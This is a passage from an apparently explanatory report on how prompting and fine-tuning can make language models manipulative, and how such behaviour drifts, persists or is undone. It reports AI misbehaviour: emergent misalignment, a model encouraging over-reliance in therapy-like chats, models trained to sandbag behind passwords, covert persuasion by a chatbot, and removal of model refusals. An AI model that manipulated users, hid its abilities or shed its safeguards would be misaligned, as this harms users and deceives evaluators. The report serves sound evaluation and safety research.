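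More worryingly, innocent prompts can have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the effects of insecure code, then told it to be truth-seeking or honest. The inoculated model gave misaligned answers under these prompts, while the original model did not. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation earlier in training, using an invented word as the marker, and reports that every related cue tested increased misalignment.

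A prompt's wording only roughly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal signals under each prompt with its average signals on the inoculated training examples. For the 7B model, this similarity correlated at 0.89 with the amount of misbehaviour, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the text. A developer could use such a measure to look for risky prompts, but only with access to those signals.

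Training a model on its own answers may reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. When they tested the model on other questions with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had learned from its own false answers, compared with 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Not every model they tested showed this improvement.

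None of these experiments used inoculation on a model trained to persuade. A company could try it on a sales assistant, with a training prompt that asks for pushy, one-sided arguments, hoping to make the finished model less pushy elsewhere. But if the experiments' results also hold for persuasion, anyone who can write the system prompt could bring the pushiness back, and an ordinary instruction about selling might do so by accident.

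## How long does the behaviour last, and who can stop it?

Prompted behaviour often weakens even while the prompt is still in place. Fine-tuned behaviour lasts as long as anyone runs the changed weights, although more training can remove most of it. How long people stay persuaded is a separate matter. In one experiment, eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot barely changed people's opinions, while a single open conversation had a large effect.

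### Drift within one conversation

Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation with a copy of itself, as *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts. They suspected attention decay. For each new token, a model divides a fixed total of attention among everything in its context. If it divided attention evenly, a system prompt of p tokens followed by n tokens of conversation would receive this share:

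share = p / (p + n)

If a model spread its attention evenly across all tokens, a 200-token prompt would get 20% of it after 800 tokens of conversation and 2% after 9,800. Real attention is far from even, so this only shows why a prompt might lose influence as a conversation grows.

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) compared nine models in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* and found more identity drift in the larger ones.

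Newer models still drift from their instructions over long conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models keep following requirements, such as a format or a word limit, over 50 turns. Performance fell even when there was only one requirement. When the researchers added or replaced requirements at random points, it fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also declined significantly.

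*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured the drift of a whole character. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were told to play a student with ADHD describing a school day to a friend. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each side. The same four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54 after every fourth turn. The table shows the results with no correction and with three kinds of correction. The last column shows how much each correction slowed the decline after turn 8, when the corrections began.

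| Correction | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full character description again | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without a correction, the score fell by about 20 points, with about 8 of those lost between turns 4 and 8 according to the paper's fitted slopes. The character had therefore faded noticeably by the model's fourth reply. The reminder and the repeated description each applied to only one reply, and sending five instead of three made little difference. The most successful correction needed another model to monitor the conversation and write new instructions.

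The effect of a manipulative prompt could fade in the same way, since guilt-tripping a user is also far from how developers train models to behave. There is some evidence that it does. Kowal and colleagues saw persuasion attempts become rarer as conversations went on, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely kept up a prompted deception when Vaugrante and colleagues asked follow-up questions. But in a sales conversation, unlike a chat about school, a customer who keeps raising objections keeps reminding the model of its goal, and Leins and colleagues suggest that such cues could slow the drift. Most experiments on persuading people involve ten messages or fewer from each side, so they can't show whether a manipulative prompt would still work an hour later.

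Fine-tuned behaviour should be steadier than prompted behaviour because it doesn't depend on instructions staying in the context. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, it held up better in the second reply. Leins and colleagues also cite research in which reinforcement learning on whole conversations reduced characters' inconsistency by more than 55%.

However, trained behaviour can drift too. The ordinary helpful assistant is a product of fine-tuning, and in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked how far three open models moved away from it. They found a direction in each model's internal signals that separates the default assistant from other characters, such as ghosts and bards. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt. All three models stayed close to the default when the user wanted help with code or writing,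 but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

The drift sometimes led to behaviour that looks manipulative. In one conversation, a simulated user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, and Qwen 3 32B presented itself as a uniquely understanding companion. Lu and colleagues report that models in such conversations can encourage people to rely on them too much and withdraw from others. These are case studies, so they don't show how often this happens. Nobody had prompted or trained the models to do this, so a model that drifts away from a manipulative prompt won't necessarily drift towards good behaviour.

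### When the prompt goes missing

A system prompt seems permanent to users because the operator's software sends it again with every request. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a fault that interrupted this in a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received automatic check-ins between conversations. The software sent Paul's character description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history was still there.

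In a reconstruction, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong when the description was missing after the first turn, compared with none of 20 when the software sent it every time. In the sessions that went wrong, the model typically treated Paul as someone else and the user's message as not meant for it. Putting the description back restored Paul in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried this.

The conversation history could sometimes keep the model in character by itself. When the user and Paul had just had a conversation full of Paul's personality, all 20 sessions kept the character after the description disappeared. After a single automatic check-in, something went wrong in all ten sessions. The model's earlier replies probably worked like the examples in many-shot prompting, and a dull automatic exchange gave it a different pattern to continue.

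If manipulation works the same way, an assistant that has been pressuring a customer might continue for a while after the operator deletes the instruction. A new conversation would start without the instruction or the history. The experiment used one model and a harmless character, though, so this is only a reasonable guess.

The loss was also hard to notice. Some sessions seemed to return to normal after a user's correction, but only 1 of the 18 agents in those sessions still identified itself as Paul, compared with all 17 in the control group. A transcript may therefore not show which instructions a model is following.

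Fine-tuning leaves no prompt to lose, so the operator can end the behaviour only by switching to another model or training this one again.

### Contrary instructions

Even if an operator wants manipulation, the user or the company that provides the model might tell it to stop. *SEQUOR* also tested what happens when a user replaces one requirement with another. According to the summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), performance returns to its original level after the replacement but then declines faster. A user who asks a model to stop pressuring them may therefore have to ask again.

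Ordinary requests can also weaken a prompted role. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a user told Qwen 3 32B to act as a broker of inside information, and the model answered a series of unethical questions. The user then asked for several practical explanations, which moved the model back towards its default character. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half of the reruns.

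A fine-tuned character seems harder to dislodge than a prompted one. *Open Character Training* (2025) compares characters created by system prompts, activation steering and fine-tuning, then adds instructions meant to break the role. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that fine-tuned characters are more robust than prompted ones and that fine-tuning also does better than steering. However, fine-tuning takes more work. The training sets in *Open Character Training* averaged about 8 million tokens, while a system prompt can be a few sentences.

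These tests measured personality, not manipulation. Contrary instructions can also backfire on a fine-tuned model. In the inoculation experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, telling a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to be honest brought out misbehaviour that was absent without the instruction.

### Undoing harmful fine-tuning

Early evidence suggested that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on a small number of correct answers. This suppressed the misalignment, even when the correct answers came from a different field.

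The researchers warn that other kinds of misbehaviour may not respond so well. For example, their helpful-only version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users without any prompting, and fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this more common.

Harmful examples can help correct a misaligned model if it learns to match a well-behaved model's predictions on them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each possible next token. The researchers trained a misaligned student to match a well-behaved teacher's probabilities on 800 of the examples that had made the student misbehave, and misalignment fell close to zero. This could be useful to a developer that has the bad data and an undamaged copy of the model but no good answers to train it on.

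Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained models alternately on good and bad data. The models appeared to recover quickly, but most of the apparent speed disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in answer length. A model may learn the length of the new answers before it learns anything else, which could make it look better behaved than it is.

The other problem is that misbehaviour can persist where standard questions don't reveal it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. More good examples produced much better results on the standard questions. But even after 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers at a low rate when its system prompt resembled the original coding task. A second set of harmless data gave similar results.

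Activation steering corrects a model without retraining, but in one experiment it worked much better on dishonesty than on misalignment in general. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama 3.3 70B model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Two ways of steering it towards honesty reduced this to 24.2% and 20.8%. On a separate honesty test, the same steering raised the model's score from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, well above the 56.3% it had scored before that training, though honesty alone would not stop a model from manipulating people.

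None of these experiments began with a model trained to manipulate, so the same corrections might not work on one. They probably would largely work, for the same reason that refusals are easy to remove. But only someone who controls the weights can apply them, and an operator who trained a model to manipulate has no reason to.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A model can keep manipulating people for months with little effect, while a single conversation can have an effect that lasts for weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested prolonged manipulation in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same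 and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The open conversation changed them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Arguing with a concealed aim may count as manipulation, but the experiment measured persuasion, not how often the chatbot used tactics such as guilt or false urgency.

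The paper's abstract describes the covert chatbot as "custom-built", which could mean a hidden system prompt, fine-tuning or both. So the result is not evidence that either method works better.

The covert effect could easily be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, which is larger than the estimated effect. Adjusting for people's earlier views would make the estimate more precise, but even without that adjustment, the top of the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

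Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. This is a good argument about politics, since most people presumably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, and the covert version may have had few chances to argue. The argument is weaker for subjects that people bring up themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot every week about their savings, health or loneliness gives it many more chances, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then.

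The effect of open persuasion fades, but not immediately. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior author on two large sets of experiments, says that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. The British figure is somewhat higher than the one in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. If a third of a 21-point change lasted a month, 7 points would remain, still far more than eight weeks of covert argument achieved.

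Withdrawing a manipulative model doesn't undo its effect on people's opinions. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the change, at least in the short term. Using such conversations to undo the effect after a model is withdrawn would require knowing who had talked to it.

### Who can see it and who can stop it

The table shows who can intervene, and separates models that a company runs for its customers from open models that an operator downloads, because who runs the model matters more here than whether the operator used a prompt or fine-tuning.

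| Route | Who can inspect it | Who can stop it | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or examples on a company's model | Company and operator | Either | The text |
| Fine-tuning API | Company and operator | Either | The training data |
| Prompt on a downloaded model | Operator | Operator | The text and the model |
| Fine-tuning of a downloaded model | Operator | Operator | The data and the changed model |

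A company that runs the model can read the system prompt, but a manipulative prompt can look innocent, so the model's replies are usually better evidence. With a fine-tuning API, the company can also screen the training data before the job starts and test the finished model before the customer uses it. The test matters because, as Qi and colleagues found, ordinary training data can weaken refusals too.

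A company can also limit drift by acting on the model's internal signals. Lu and colleagues call their version activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal signal at one layer, v is the direction of the default assistant, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the signal points that way, and τ is the lowest value allowed for ⟨h, v⟩. If τ is 5 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 6, nothing changes. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises it to 5 (when v has length 1). The researchers applied this to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies to prompts meant to change the model's character fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use the cap, so it protects users from drift and from other users' prompts but not from an operator who has downloaded the model.

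Companies can withdraw a customised model as well. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but its policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance concerns. It scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on October 23, 2026. A customer who built a manipulative assistant on one of them would have to train a new model. An operator who relied on a prompt could paste it into the replacement, although the new model might refuse to follow it.

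Customers can sometimes keep fine-tuning a closed model after one provider shuts down its service. OpenAI is closing its own service, but Microsoft has extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers of its Foundry platform (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). According to the February announcement, hundreds of customers had already put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions. Microsoft can screen data and withdraw models as OpenAI can, so the models remain under a company's control. Google has the same control over the Gemini models it tunes for customers.

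Nobody has comparable control over released weights. The developer can stop distributing a model or publish a safer version, and a hosting company can close a customer's account, but neither can change the copies people have already downloaded. The developer can act most effectively before release, by training a copy to be as harmful as possible and deciding whether the result is acceptable. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss for risks such as biological weapons, and a developer could do the same for manipulation.

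## What does a test that uses only prompts miss?

A test that uses only prompts measures how a model responds to the prompts someone tried. It can miss skills for which nobody found the right prompt, and it can't measure what further training would add. In experiments on models with deliberately hidden skills, training on one example was often enough to recover most of what ordinary prompts had missed. But those experiments used tasks such as coding, where software can check the answers. Testing whether manipulation works requires human participants, and ethics limits what researchers can do to them.

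### Skills behind a password

Greenblatt and Roger distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, for example by including a French dictionary in a test of translating French words. A tester who hasn't found a prompt that works can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or would show it with a different prompt.

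Researchers know of only a few naturally hidden skills in language models, so in 2024 one team trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt included a password. Without the password, each model imitated a much weaker model. For example, a coding model with seven billion parameters learned to write programs as badly as a model with one billion.

A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a model can learn much less from one letter than from a whole worked answer.

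Fine-tuning can also underestimate a model's ability. When trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often fell far short of their real ability, and more of the same demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and Roger point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill in coding but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

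These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. In an experiment with tiny models, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the lock was there from the start of training as when it was added later through fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that a model's abilities may be harder to elicit if it underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. That study used only tasks with clear right answers, so it can't show how well the same methods would reveal a hidden ability to manipulate.

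### How little training is enough?

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. By comparison, a rank-32 LoRA adapter for a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 262,000 parameters.

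At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. It's hard to see how a new skill could fit into so little space, so the model must already have had most of what the skill requires.

However, the comparison starts from a pretrained model without the best available prompt, and a good prompt might have closed much of the same gap. The result shows how little fine-tuning it can take to elicit a skill, but it doesn't measure how much fine-tuning adds over prompting.

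### Revealing a skill or teaching one

The main objection to testing with fine-tuning is that the training may teach a model the skill it is supposed to reveal. The essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives the example of training a model to misbehave whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, could probably learn to do this, but its success wouldn't show that it could do so before the training.

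How much this matters depends on who can train the model. If the weights are open, an attacker can teach the model new skills as well as reveal old ones, so the test should include both. If the developer keeps the weights and offers no fine-tuning, users can elicit only what prompts can elicit, and a test that teaches the model to manipulate will overstate the danger from those users.

A model's scores before and after training don't settle the matter, because a hidden skill and a missing one can produce the same score at the start. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes measuring how much information the model absorbs on the way:

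EDL = (ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓn) − n·L

Here ℓ1 is the model's loss, in bits, on the first training answer before training on it, ℓ2 is the same for the second answer, and so on. L is the finished model's average loss on new answers. Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.5 after 100 examples. If one reaches 0.5 after three examples, its excess description length (EDL) is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 bits. If the other improves steadily over all 100, its EDL is about 75 bits. The first model probably already had the skill, while the second probably learned it during training.

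*Bits That Count* reports this difference in real models. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model already knew. The tasks included arithmetic, science questions and following instructions.

The measure would be harder to interpret for manipulation. A model can quickly learn the format of a sales chat, which makes the training conversations less surprising without making the model any more persuasive. A trick that works on only a few vulnerable people would also add little to the total, because EDL gives rare situations little weight. Simpler checks, which testers can combine, are probably more useful:

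- **Very few examples.** If a handful of demonstrations produces a large improvement, the model probably had the skill already.
- **Training on another subject.** A tester could train a model to persuade people to donate to charity and then test it on investments. An improvement can't come from memorised arguments about investments, although the model might still have learned a general technique.
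- **Matched controls.** A second copy of the model should get the same amount of training on ordinary conversations about the same subjects. Any improvement in this copy can't come from demonstrations of manipulation.

The second check is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. In the password experiments, training on one locked subject often unlocked others, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little. And if a model underperforms only on the subject of the test, training it on something else might never correct the problem.

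Another of Greenblatt and Roger's experiments shows why controls are needed. They trained locked models on more answers from the weak model that the locked models already imitated. This slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, even though the new answers were no better than those the locked models were already giving.

### Why manipulation is harder to test

Manipulation can't be tested the way a program can, by running it thousands of times overnight to see whether it works. Software can count manipulative cues, but Akbulut and colleagues argue that benchmarks can't measure success, because manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind or behaviour. Tests with simulated users are useful only to the extent that those users resemble real ones.

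Detecting a small effect takes many participants. Under the two prompts in the Gemini experiments, 46% and 49% of opponents switched sides on policy questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 4,300 people in each group. For a difference of ten percentage points, it would need about 390. A small study can therefore miss a real difference between prompting and fine-tuning. Results also differed between countries and subjects, so a developer can't safely apply the result of one large experiment everywhere.

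Ethics also limits the test. Akbulut and colleagues say researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, so they use small bonuses and fictitious products as a stand-in for serious decisions. Someone who gives up part of a bonus for an imaginary supplement might not hand over their savings. This problem grows as fine-tuning improves, because it is harder to justify letting people talk to a more dangerous model.

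Training is also difficult. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and collecting those scores from people would mean letting the model practise manipulation on them. Simulated listeners avoid this, but the model may learn tricks that work only on them. For example, the courtroom models invented evidence for a juror that had instructions to believe it. Human demonstrations are limited too. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* notes that a model may do better with a strategy no person would use, which in persuasion could be as simple as writing hundreds of words in a few seconds.

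### A worst-case test in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI has shown what a more thorough test could look like. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open model should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expertise in training models, the ability to collect specialised data, and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, and then modified gpt-oss as such an attacker might.

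The researchers first removed the model's refusals. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train it to answer specialist questions and search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The fine-tuned model still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused, training produced no clear improvement. The researchers also tried imitating successful solutions and choosing the best of several attempts, but neither added more than four percentage points.

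Testing only the released model would have given badly misleading results on the biology benchmark where it refused to answer, but roughly correct results on hacking. This fits the evidence on persuasion, where removing refusals helps an operator little if the model already complies.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. One was to report how often the model refused before and after training, and to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing results for a copy of the model with only its refusals removed. METR was less satisfied with the decision rule, because OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for a "High" level of capability.

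Even a thorough test of an open model can go out of date. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a developer can't reproduce the work of the whole machine learning research community, which may later find better ways to train the same weights. OpenAI also judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with existing open models. Wallace and colleagues caution that successive releases could each look like a small step and still add up to a serious risk.

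The gpt-oss test did not cover manipulation. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's framework tracked biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement at the time. Google DeepMind did test Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, but its published experiments compared system prompts, not fine-tuned copies. Neither test shows how manipulative a model could become if someone with OpenAI's resources trained it for that purpose.

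### What the EU and company frameworks ask for

Two articles of the EU's AI Act address manipulation. Article 5, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An experiment with small bonuses can't establish that a practice meets this condition. Article 55 sets separate obligations for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models.

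Companies can show they meet the Article 55 obligations by following a code that independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security part. The list does not include Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which have all released open models.

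The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, biological and other weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through means that include persuasion. A signatory that counted only guilt trips and false urgency would therefore miss part of the risk.

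The code also requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". It mentions fine-tuning and prompt engineering as example methods, so it does not require fine-tuning in every case. But signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If those people could fine-tune it, through a company's service or by downloading the weights, a test that uses only prompts would be hard to defend.

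For each of the four named risks, signatories must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests failed to bring out everything the model can do. It isn't obvious what the tiers for manipulation should measure. Tiers based on manipulative cues could misjudge how much the model influences people, and tiers based on how many people change their minds would also count those persuaded by honest arguments.

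Signatories must also monitor their models after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that signatories met in July 2026 and discussed using information from real-world use to complement tests before release. This could be especially valuable for manipulation, because real users make the high-stakes decisions that experiments have to avoid. However, a developer is unlikely to see what people do with a fine-tuned copy of an open model on their own computers.

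Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this capability level exploratory. The company kept it in the framework's April 2026 update. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that version for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

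The definition gives no threshold for a substantial change in beliefs. In the policy experiments, Gemini 3 Pro persuaded nearly half of opponents to switch sides, but almost a third of those who only read cards also switched. Without a threshold set in advance, a company could describe the same result as either alarming or reassuring.

### A fair comparison

Researchers could measure the elicitation gap for manipulation by randomly assigning people to six versions of the same model. The table shows a possible design. "Best instruction" means the most effective written prompt the researchers can find for that version.

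| Version | Change to the weights | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | Help the user decide |
| Prompted | None | Best instruction |
| Many-shot | None | Best instruction and example conversations |
| Helpful-only | Refusals removed | Best instruction |
| Fine-tuned | Trained on the same example conversations | Best instruction |
| Training control | Trained on ordinary conversations | Best instruction |

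The many-shot and fine-tuned versions use the same examples, so the difference between them comes from the method. The training control shows how much fine-tuning changes the model regardless of what the conversations contain. If E is the average effect on people, the elicitation gap between the fine-tuned and prompted versions splits into two parts:

E(fine-tuned) − E(prompted) = [E(helpful-only) − E(prompted)] + [E(fine-tuned) − E(helpful-only)]

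The difference between the prompted and helpful-only versions estimates the gain from willingness, and the difference between the helpful-only and fine-tuned versions estimates the gain from skill. For instance, if the prompted version moves people by 12 points, the helpful-only version by 15 and the fine-tuned version by 16, then three of the four extra points come from willingness. The split is approximate because a helpful-only model may still hold back on some tasks.

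Researchers should put equal effort into prompting and fine-tuning. They could allow each the same number of working hours and practice conversations with simulated users, and settle on the final versions before any participant sees them. The fine-tuned model needs its own prompt search, since training can make a model worse at following instructions. Training several copies with different random seeds is also worthwhile, because copies trained on the same data can behave quite differently.

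The test topics should not appear in either the examples or the training data. They should include at least one on which the ordinary model often refuses and one on which it rarely does, because the benefit of removing refusals will probably differ between them.

The researchers should record compliance, tactics and efficacy separately. Judges who don't know which version wrote a reply can decide whether it is an attempt to persuade and which manipulative cues it contains, while fact-checkers look for false claims and misleading omissions. Measuring participants' beliefs and choices again a month later would show whether the replies had a lasting effect. Giving the fine-tuned version the neutral prompt in simulated conversations would show whether it manipulates without being told to.

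Simulated users can screen out versions that are too dangerous for people to talk to. Testing the rest on people would require fictitious products, small stakes and a thorough explanation afterwards, as in Google DeepMind's experiments. With six groups, the study would need about 2,300 people to detect a difference of ten percentage points in the share who switch sides on a single subject, and about 26,000 to detect a difference of three. The second number is large, but the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants, counting repeat participants each time.
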